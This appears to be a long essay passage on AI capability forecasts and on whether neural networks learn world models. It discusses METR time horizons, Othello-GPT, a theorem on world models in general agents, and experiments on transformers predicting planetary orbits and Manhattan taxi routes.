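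In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. By his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge chose the line of attack, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and steered the work to the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Devlin's forecast about valuable help therefore came true for the problem he had named. His other suggestion, that people can solve the problem and AI can't, is harder to score because neither did it alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thinks that current AI could not have solved it alone.

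The proof's acceptance also refuted an enthusiast's forecast. At the Computer History Museum in 2025, Bubeck said that language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept these results until humans could fully grasp them. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without a readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at about 60,000 pages. Yet one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

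Lean rejects every faulty step, so a system that often makes mistakes can still end up with a correct proof. Doctors and lawyers have no such checker, so a model this good at mathematics may still be unreliable elsewhere. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more with mathematics than with other fields, and he compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess. OpenAI expects more, and argues that the ability to keep a long argument coherent will be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. They disagree about how well success in mathematics transfers to other fields, which later results can settle without a verdict on whether Claude understands prime numbers.

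### Forecasts from measured performance

Some forecasters extrapolate from past trends without asking whether AI understands. The best-known trend comes from METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster.

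On January 14, 2026, a METR researcher used this trend to forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. The researcher raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the best horizon would be below about 40 hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative" and replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours.

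METR can no longer check that guess with its current tasks. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already expanded the task set in January. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

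Extending a trend also requires judging which part of it to extend. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. At those rates, a five-hour horizon would reach 15 or 50 hours after a year. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies use their computing power. This prediction relies on a theory of what causes progress, though not on a theory of understanding.

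Forecasters without a shared theory also did badly on the Riemann hypothesis. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was for a proof in the 2040s as of July and in 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many participants don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but not 2026.

METR's trend has a clear advantage over LeCun's table because its misses have a size and a direction, so the researcher could correct the forecast within weeks. It has an equally clear weakness for anyone deciding where to use a model, because a model's horizon can't be used to predict which particular tasks it will complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the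 rest. Predicting which of these groups a new task belongs to requires other methods.

### What a record like this can show

Counting the failed forecasts on each side doesn't show which side forecasts better. A forecast that AI will *never* do something can be proven wrong on any day but can't be proven right by any particular date, so all the settled forecasts of this kind are failures, however good the forecasters were. Enthusiasts who say that AI will do something *eventually* have the opposite advantage, because their forecasts can only be settled by coming true. Vitor and Alexander avoided both problems by setting a deadline.

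People also choose which cases to retell. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the one that made headlines was a success. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence in this respect because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Skeptics also choose their cases. Marcus published the prompts on which GPT-4o failed, but we can't tell from them how often it fails on prompts that people normally use.

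Even a clearly failed forecast doesn't show which of its assumptions was wrong. Each forecast combined a verdict with a further claim, such as "a system without a world model can't draw these pictures". When the pictures appeared, Vitor could give up either one. Vitor could keep the verdict by giving up the other claim, but forecasters can't use a verdict until they know what follows from it. The repeated failures give them good reason to distrust the step from "it doesn't understand" to "it will never do this".

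The record is much weaker evidence about the structural view, because none of these forecasters had looked inside a model. Bender, Koller, LeCun and Devlin reasoned from the kind of data that models learn from, while Vitor and Marcus reasoned mainly from models' mistakes. A forecast based on a careful search for a world model inside a system would be of a different kind, whether or not the search found one.

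## What a world model is and whether general competence requires one

Researchers can test whether a system contains a world model only if they first define the term, but they use it loosely. According to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), it has no precise definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" because people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and sometimes programs that only choose actions.

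### Four directions and a million lists

A robot starts facing north and makes a series of quarter turns. A program receives the list of turns, such as RRL, and has to determine whether the robot now faces the only window, which is in the east wall. There are more than a million possible lists of 20 turns (2²⁰), but the answer depends only on which of four directions the robot ends up facing.

A program that works out the direction first has a world model in the most basic sense. It has a set of states (north, east, south and west), a mapping s that assigns each input x to a state, and a rule h that turns each state into an output:

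output = h(s(x))

The input affects the program's output only through the program's state. L and RRR both leave the robot facing west, so the program gives the same answer for both, and the answers still match if the same turns are added to each.

A look-up table could also satisfy this equation if we counted every list as its own state, but it would lack the structure of the four directions. In the room, a right turn takes the robot from north to east, however it came to face north. The four-state program reproduces this for every list, but nothing in the table connects the entry for L with the entry for RRR.

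Now suppose a program uses the rule of thumb that the robot faces the window exactly when the list has one more R than L. The rule is right for every list of one or two turns and for seven of the eight lists of three. It fails on LLL because three left turns also leave the robot facing east. The difference between right and left turns is relevant, but the rule doesn't account for the fact that four turns in the same direction return the robot to its original heading.

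Another program might keep the correct direction in its memory but take its answers from a table. Anyone who read the memory would find the right direction every time, but changing the stored direction from east to south would not change the program's answer.

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested whether older language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were using a world model or a rule of thumb. They gave the models code for drawing pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The best model was right 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. The models' estimates rose with the number of pulleys, as they would if the models were counting pulleys. The models could usually tell a working system from one whose parts were scattered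 at random, but they did no better than guessing when the other system was properly connected and still passed no force to the weight.

### Tests for a neural network

A neural network has no labeled memory to read, so researchers need tests. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose these:

- A simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover the state of the world from the network's internal activations. This function is a probe.
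- No equally simple function can recover the state from the input. If one could, the network would not have had to learn it.
- No equally simple function can recover the state from the output. A network trained to name the robot's direction would have to represent it anyway.
- The state, as the probe reads it, determines some aspect of the output, so that changing the state changes that aspect in a predictable way.

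They call a world model "learned" if it passes the second test, "emergent" if it passes the third and "causal" if it passes the fourth. If the state determines the whole output, as in the equation above, the model is "causally complete". They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, though a small network trained on modular addition might have one.

One of their examples is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed this neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron is a causal world model of the writer's mood, but not a complete one, because mood alone doesn't determine the next character.

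The second test is easy to overlook. Researchers have used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of language models. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of this kind, so it would take more work to show that the models had learned anything beyond it.

Li and colleagues choose to look for a world model inside the network. Some other researchers test for one through behavior, as Keyon Vafa did with taxi routes. Li and colleagues object to behavioral tests because a table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and they see no point in calling that table a model of the game.

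Philosophers reached a similar position while working on a different problem. Many think that a representation shares the structure of what it represents, as a map does. But shared structure is very easy to find, because some mapping connects almost any two complicated things. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) therefore also requires the system to use the shared structure.

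Rats are the standard example. Each "place cell" in a rat's brain is most active when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighboring places are strongly connected to each other. In several theories of how rats plan a route, the brain uses this pattern of connections to find a short way to a goal. If these theories are right, the rat succeeds because the pattern matches the layout of its surroundings.

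In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies both conditions to language models. A match between activations and the world might be a coincidence. Or the activations might match a pattern in text that happens to resemble the world, in which case the pattern in the text would explain the model's success. A probe alone can't rule out either possibility. An intervention can show that a model uses the structure, which makes coincidence much less likely, but it may not settle whether the structure belongs to the world or to the text.

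### Othello-GPT

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had already taken part in the best-known search for a world model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes this search, which used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color.

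The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The researchers gave it no rules or information about the board. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because Othello allows far too many different games.

The team first trained probes that recovered the contents of each square from the model's activations. Partway through the model's computation, they then changed the activations to represent a different board and let the remaining layers run. The model's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, later used simpler edits and almost always got the model to output only legal moves for the edited position.

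This is good evidence for both of the philosophers' conditions. The activations share the structure of the board, and the model uses them to choose its moves. However, the first experiment used nonlinear probes, which might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by recovering the board with linear probes. These probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

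Researchers who later examined the internals of Othello-GPT found many independent rules for tracking the board, each concerned with a small part of it. Some neurons, for example, respond to one particular diagonal pattern of discs. The researchers did not find a single compact procedure for tracking the whole board. They couldn't rule one out, but their best guess was that the model used only the rules.

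So a system can have a world model and still rely on rules of thumb. In the robot example, one program had the world model and another used rules of thumb, but Othello-GPT seems to use rules of thumb to work out the state of the board. It still roughly satisfies Li and colleagues' definition, which doesn't specify how a network arrives at a state. They recommend reading an approximate fit as a sign of a world model that "only partially explains the system's behavior".

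Predicting the model's errors requires knowing the rules it uses to compute the board as well as the board itself. If the model used one general procedure, we might expect it to work equally well in every position, but with hundreds of local rules, errors should cluster around patterns the rules miss.

### A theorem about competent agents

Othello-GPT shows that a network can acquire a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently competent system must have one, given certain assumptions and a different definition of "world model".

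They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The board representation inside Othello-GPT would not qualify by itself, because it covers only the current position.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two possible actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In an invented example, a robot in a building gets through a sticking door 35% of the time when it pushes.

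The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also let the agent succeed by completing either of two sequences.

Richens and colleagues define competence by a regret bound, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

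P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

An agent with δ = 0 succeeds as often as the best possible agent would, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often. Even an agent that achieves a hard goal only 2% of the time is perfect on that goal if no agent could do better.

### Learning about the door from the robot's choices

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the door opens but can only give the robot goals and see what it does first. The observer offers this choice:

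- Flash your light, then push the door 20 times and get through at most k times.
- Beep, then push the door 20 times and get through more than k times.

The robot's signal, a flash or a beep, shows which option it is pursuing. Whenever the robot gets through the door, it walks back to it. This goal has a depth of 41, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each push (reaching the door and pushing it, then the result).

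A perfect robot picks the option that is more likely to succeed. The number of times it gets through follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| k | At most k times | More than k times | Perfect robot's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Beep |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Beep |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Flash |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Flash |

The observer raises k from zero and notes the first value at which the robot flashes, here 7. The estimate is this value minus a half, divided by the number of pushes:

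(7 − 0.5) / 20 = 0.325

The true figure is 0.35. If the goals involved 200 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.3475. The observer can make these estimates without ever watching the robot push the door.

An imperfect robot gives a less exact estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore make either choice when k is 6 or 7, but not when k is 5 or 8. The first flash can come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate will be between 0.275 and 0.375.

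In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the imperfect robot, with n = 41 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.15, so the estimates above are well within it. (The proof uses k/20 instead of subtracting the half, which makes little difference.) The error shrinks as the robot becomes more competent or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent far from the best must carry accurate information about its environment if the bound holds for sufficiently deep goals.

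Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler choices are enough. The observer can let the robot choose between getting through several times in a row and failing several times in a row. A perfect robot chooses failing twice (0.65², or 42%) over getting through once (35%), but getting through once over failing three times (27%). From these two choices, the observer can tell that the probability of getting through is between 0.318 and 0.382.

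Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, a robot could satisfy the bound by tossing a coin every time to decide whether to flash or beep, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. If the robot can push or pull the door and has to get through immediately, it needs to know only which action is more likely to work. It would push if the chances of success were 35% for pushing and 10% for pulling, and also if they were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices from which we can't infer bounds on any individual transition probability.

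Deeper goals such as "at most 7 times out of 20" reveal more because they make the robot compare the door's behavior with a specific frequency, whereas the one-step goal only made it compare pushing with pulling.

### What each side can take from the theorem

People who hold the structural view can cite the conclusion that an agent competent at enough long tasks must contain information about how its environment works, however its developers built or trained it. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent can't become generally competent without learning this. If nobody can learn how some part of the world works, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks there. That premise would be useful for forecasting, and it follows from a claim about structure.

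But people who hold the prediction-only view can cite the proof. It assumes only that the agent performs well enough, which people can test. The observer extracts the world model from the agent's choices alone, so the method would work even if the developer kept the system's weights secret. In the robot example, the observer learns about the door only through predictions of when the robot will flash and when it will beep.

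The theorem also covers agents that few people would credit with understanding, such as a robot that, like Block's machine, looks up every action in an enormous table. If the robot satisfied the regret bound, the observer could extract the door's probability from the table in the same way. The table would then contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, although Li and colleagues wrote their definition to exclude such cases. Richens and colleagues' paper was titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings, but the later title's "contain" suits the result better, because the information has to be somewhere in the agent's choices, but the agent need not consult anything resembling a model to make them.

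Probing the agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that the extraction misses. An agent might know exactly how the door behaves but plan so badly that it fails the regret bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then underestimate what the agent knows.

### How far the theorem applies to real systems

The theorem requires an unusual kind of competence. A robot could deliver parcels reliably for years and still do badly when asked to get through a door at most 7 times out of 20. This is clearer still when Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in. Such an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to finish quickly, as real ones usually do.

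Rare events are a more serious gap for safety. Suppose the door has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling on the robot at each push. For a perfect agent and goals of depth 41, the error bound is about 0.007, or seven times that probability. If an observer asked about 20 pushes, a robot that assigned the fall its true probability would make the same choices as one that assigned it zero. Agents have to learn about such events only if they must succeed at much deeper goals.

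The theorem also covers generalization to new goals in an unchanging environment, but not performance under a distribution shift. If someone oils the door, the old probability is wrong, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot will notice. In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough shifts must have learned what causes what, which is more than the newer theorem requires an agent to know.

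Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a meaningful regret bound, but the method still worked. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. This is encouraging because real systems will break the bound too. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model, but it is not evidence that agents built without one acquire it.

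Language models fall short of the bound unevenly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems have only "local" world models, which work for some kinds of input and not for others. A different group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), had language models predict what would happen next in five text-based environments. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the result exactly 77% of the time in a simulated household, 73% in a simulated science lab, 57% in an online shop and 49% in a text adventure. In the fifth environment, it had to predict the output of software tools and scored 0%, though the scoring was harsh because a correct answer could take many forms. A much smaller model trained on these environments reached almost 100% in the household and 49% on the tools.

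Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish how an agent stores its world model or whether it plans with it. Two programs that always chose the same moves would meet its conditions equally well, even if only one of them looked ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the activations of the chess program Leela and found that it represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on those representations.

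## Two experiments on learned world models: planetary orbits and taxi routes

Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, on two subjects whose rules people already know. One network predicted the positions of planets, and several others gave directions through Manhattan. The networks were almost always right about the next step but did much worse when the task changed. Vafa's group concluded that the networks had not learned the law of gravity or the street map. Other researchers have since retrained a network on orbits and examined the inner workings of the Manhattan networks, and they disagree with parts of that conclusion.

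### Predicting orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the sun in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law is more useful than Kepler's ellipses because it also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

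The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming the planets had stayed where they were.

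### The inductive bias probe

We can't tell from these scores whether the network works more like Kepler or more like Newton, since both methods predict orbits well. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a test they call an inductive bias probe. Rather than read the network's activations, as the name might suggest, they teach it a new task from a few examples and look at its answers for the remaining cases. If the network relies on Newton's law, it should give similar answers in cases that are similar under that law.

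The test is easier to follow in a simpler world that the paper also uses. An agent starts at the first of five positions on a line. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put. A network first learns to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, and then the researchers do the following:

1. Toss a coin for each of the five positions to label it 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the position where the agent ends up.
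3. Have the network label lists it hasn't seen.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new coin tosses, for 100 rounds in all.

The lists "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at the third position. A network that works with positions should give them the same label in every round, whatever the coins said. The measure of how well it *respects* states is

R = Pr(same label | same position)

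The lists "right" and "right, right" end at different positions, and the coins give those positions different labels in about half of the rounds. The measure of how well the network *distinguishes* states is

D = 1 − Pr(same label | different positions)

The researchers need both measures because a network that labeled every input 0 would always give inputs in the same state the same label, but would never distinguish between states. They rescale the results so that 0 means the labels carry no information about position and 1 is a perfect score.

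In the five-position world, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a list one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The agent can't move left from the first position or right from the last, while the three middle positions all allow the same moves. The transformer confused positions that allow the same moves more often than positions that allow different moves.

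### Five laws of gravity

In the orbit experiment, a state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Each new task was to compute a weighted sum of these numbers, and the researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often produced similar outputs for planets in very different states, and different outputs for planets in nearly the same state.

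A more direct test used the force itself. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the sun's pull, mostly on 9,000 simulated systems. They took its predictions for 1,000 moments in other systems, where it had seen the force at only two moments each, and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit them. They did this with five different samples and got five different formulas, including these two:

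F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance. The search program found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle, so it didn't cause this failure.

Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five sets of predictions came from the same fine-tuned network. The predictions may not have followed any short formula, in which case the search would have returned whatever happened to fit each sample. Either way, the network didn't use Newton's law on a task where it would have helped. The researchers got no better result when they trained a transformer on systems of just two bodies with similar masses.

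### Did better probe scores mean better transfer?

If the probe measures something useful, it should help predict which networks will adapt well to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues checked this with Othello, the board game that Othello-GPT learned. They tested five network designs, each in one version that had learned to predict moves and another that started from random weights. The new tasks were to work out from a list of moves which color had more discs overall, which had more along the edges, and whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board. They report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

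The paper's own numbers don't support this. It prints the correlations without plus or minus signs. Recalculating them from the published scores, using the ratio R / (1 − D) that the paper uses to combine the two measures, shows that networks with higher ratios did worse on all three tasks. For accuracy on the first task, the paper prints 0.477, but the correlation is about −0.48. The ratio may be a bad summary. An untrained network got by far the highest ratio, about 23, because it scored 0.99 for distinguishing boards, even though it scored only 0.23 for respecting them.

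The transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves answered the question about the majority of discs correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the transformer that had not. The training had therefore given it something useful, but the probe did not detect it. Its probe scores were no better than the untrained transformer's (0.70 against 0.71 for respecting boards, and 0.62 against 0.84 for distinguishing them).

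The network may have carried over, among other things, an approximate board. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the contents of every square, it often got the board wrong but still got the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that these networks recover just enough of the board to determine which moves are legal. This hypothesis is useful for predicting transfer because it implies that a network will do worst on tasks that depend on parts of the board that don't affect the next move.

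### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits partly to how the original study encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Each token starts out as a random vector, so before training, neighboring bins are no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues estimated the coordinates from the original network's token vectors with a weighted sum and got an R² of only 0.86. Points from a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space can't calculate a force that depends on distance. The network must represent positions more accurately somewhere, though, or it couldn't predict them so well.

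They then trained new transformers on the raw coordinates. During training they added small random errors to the past positions, so that the networks learned to cope with their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's method needs only two, because over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

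and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. The table shows how well a weighted sum of the activations recovered the forces and the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network given a long history fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler might have, while one given a short history computes forces. The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training a network only to predict orbits does little to favor learning Newton's law. Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* compares this to how people can tell where a flying ball will go without knowing any equations.

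If this is right, a network that continues ellipses should work for ordinary orbits but fail on chaotic motion, such as that of three stars of similar mass pulling on one another. Liu therefore recommends training on a wider variety of tasks. Neither team has tested whether the network that encodes forces would predict chaotic motion correctly.

The reply also leaves Vafa's main question open. Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe on their new networks or teach them a new task that involved forces. Their evidence is that the activations contain certain quantities, but they didn't change the activations to see whether the predictions changed. Their simulated sun also had the same strength every time, so the force toward it depended only on the planet's position, which made the force easier to encode. The R² was about 0.9 even for the quantities that a network supposedly doesn't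 use, which is a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence.

### Directions through Manhattan

In the earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as text. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or northeast. One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on slightly different routes that imitated the effects of traffic, and a third on random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

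Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the network.

But a high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence than it seems. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players just fill seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

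They therefore used a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A network that recognizes the intersection should accept the same continuations after either route. The random-walk network passed this test 50% of the time, and the shortest-route network passed it 10% of the time.

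The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The random-walk network's map had streets that crossed over other streets, and some labeled northwest that ran east. To test whether the network had the right map but made occasional mistakes, the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

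Finally, they tested detours. At each turn there was some chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with a random legal one. The table shows how many of the routes were valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk network did worse still, at 51%, when, three times out of four, the researchers chose the legal turn it had rated least likely. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa uses Othello to explain why random training data helps: random players make bad moves that champions never would, so their games cover more of what can happen. Consistent with this, a network trained on championship Othello games scored 0 on the compression test, while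 one trained on random games scored 0.98.

### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the same random-walk network. (Beckmann and Queloz also wrote the philosophical defense of the structural view.) The three researchers averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection, then used these averages to identify the network's position on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, this method correctly identified the intersection on at least 90% of visits.

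The network might contain this information without using it, so the researchers tried what they call teleportation. Suppose a taxi is one move from its destination and has to go north. They subtracted the pattern for its current intersection from the activations and added the pattern for a different intersection, from which the taxi would have to go east. In 200 such scenes, the network switched to the move that suited the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used patterns for random intersections.

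The network also represents which streets connect the intersections. Probes trained on its activations on routes predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to with 89% accuracy. The researchers tested the probes on intersections whose activations were not in the probes' training data.

The network chooses among the legal moves with a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

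### How a good map can produce bad routes

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map, but its routes imply a bad one because it sometimes loses track of its position. It estimates its current position from its estimates for the last several moves. When the researchers erased those earlier estimates on routes of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the network's current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

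The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a part of its activations with only about 244 dimensions, so their patterns have to overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Usually the correct intersection is still the most active. If its signal weakens, a wrong one can become more active, and the network may output a turn that would be legal at that intersection but isn't legal where the taxi is.

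Many of these slips are harmless, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar patterns. A network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal move and can often recover its position afterward. This grouping seems to protect the taxi network against errors, although Vafa and colleagues treated the same kind of grouping in Othello as a sign that a network hadn't learned the board.

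Most of the illegal moves occurred when the network had already made 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, a situation that the training data hardly covered. Destinations were typically 9 moves away in training, but 32 in the routes that Vafa's group used to draw the map. As a result, only 0.1% of the steps in routes like those the network learned from fit this description, compared with 5.4% in the routes used for the map. Those 5.4% of steps produced 57% of the illegal moves, so an illegal move was about 24 times as likely there as elsewhere.

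Forced detours create the same situation. Each forced turn is the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Such a turn usually leads away from the destination, so a series of them leaves the taxi far away late in the route. A single forced turn doesn't weaken the position signal more than a turn the network generates itself.

Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination, the pass rate fell from 98% for the nearest destinations to 17% for the farthest. A low score therefore seems to mean that the network got lost later, while continuing the route.

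The test is also strict, because a pair fails if the network gives any step in any of 30 sampled continuations a probability of 1% or less. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a different test, partly to avoid such a threshold.

### Strengthening the position signal

If the network fails because its position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should help. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the taxi's true intersection to the activations:

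| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long routes with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful routes with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% |

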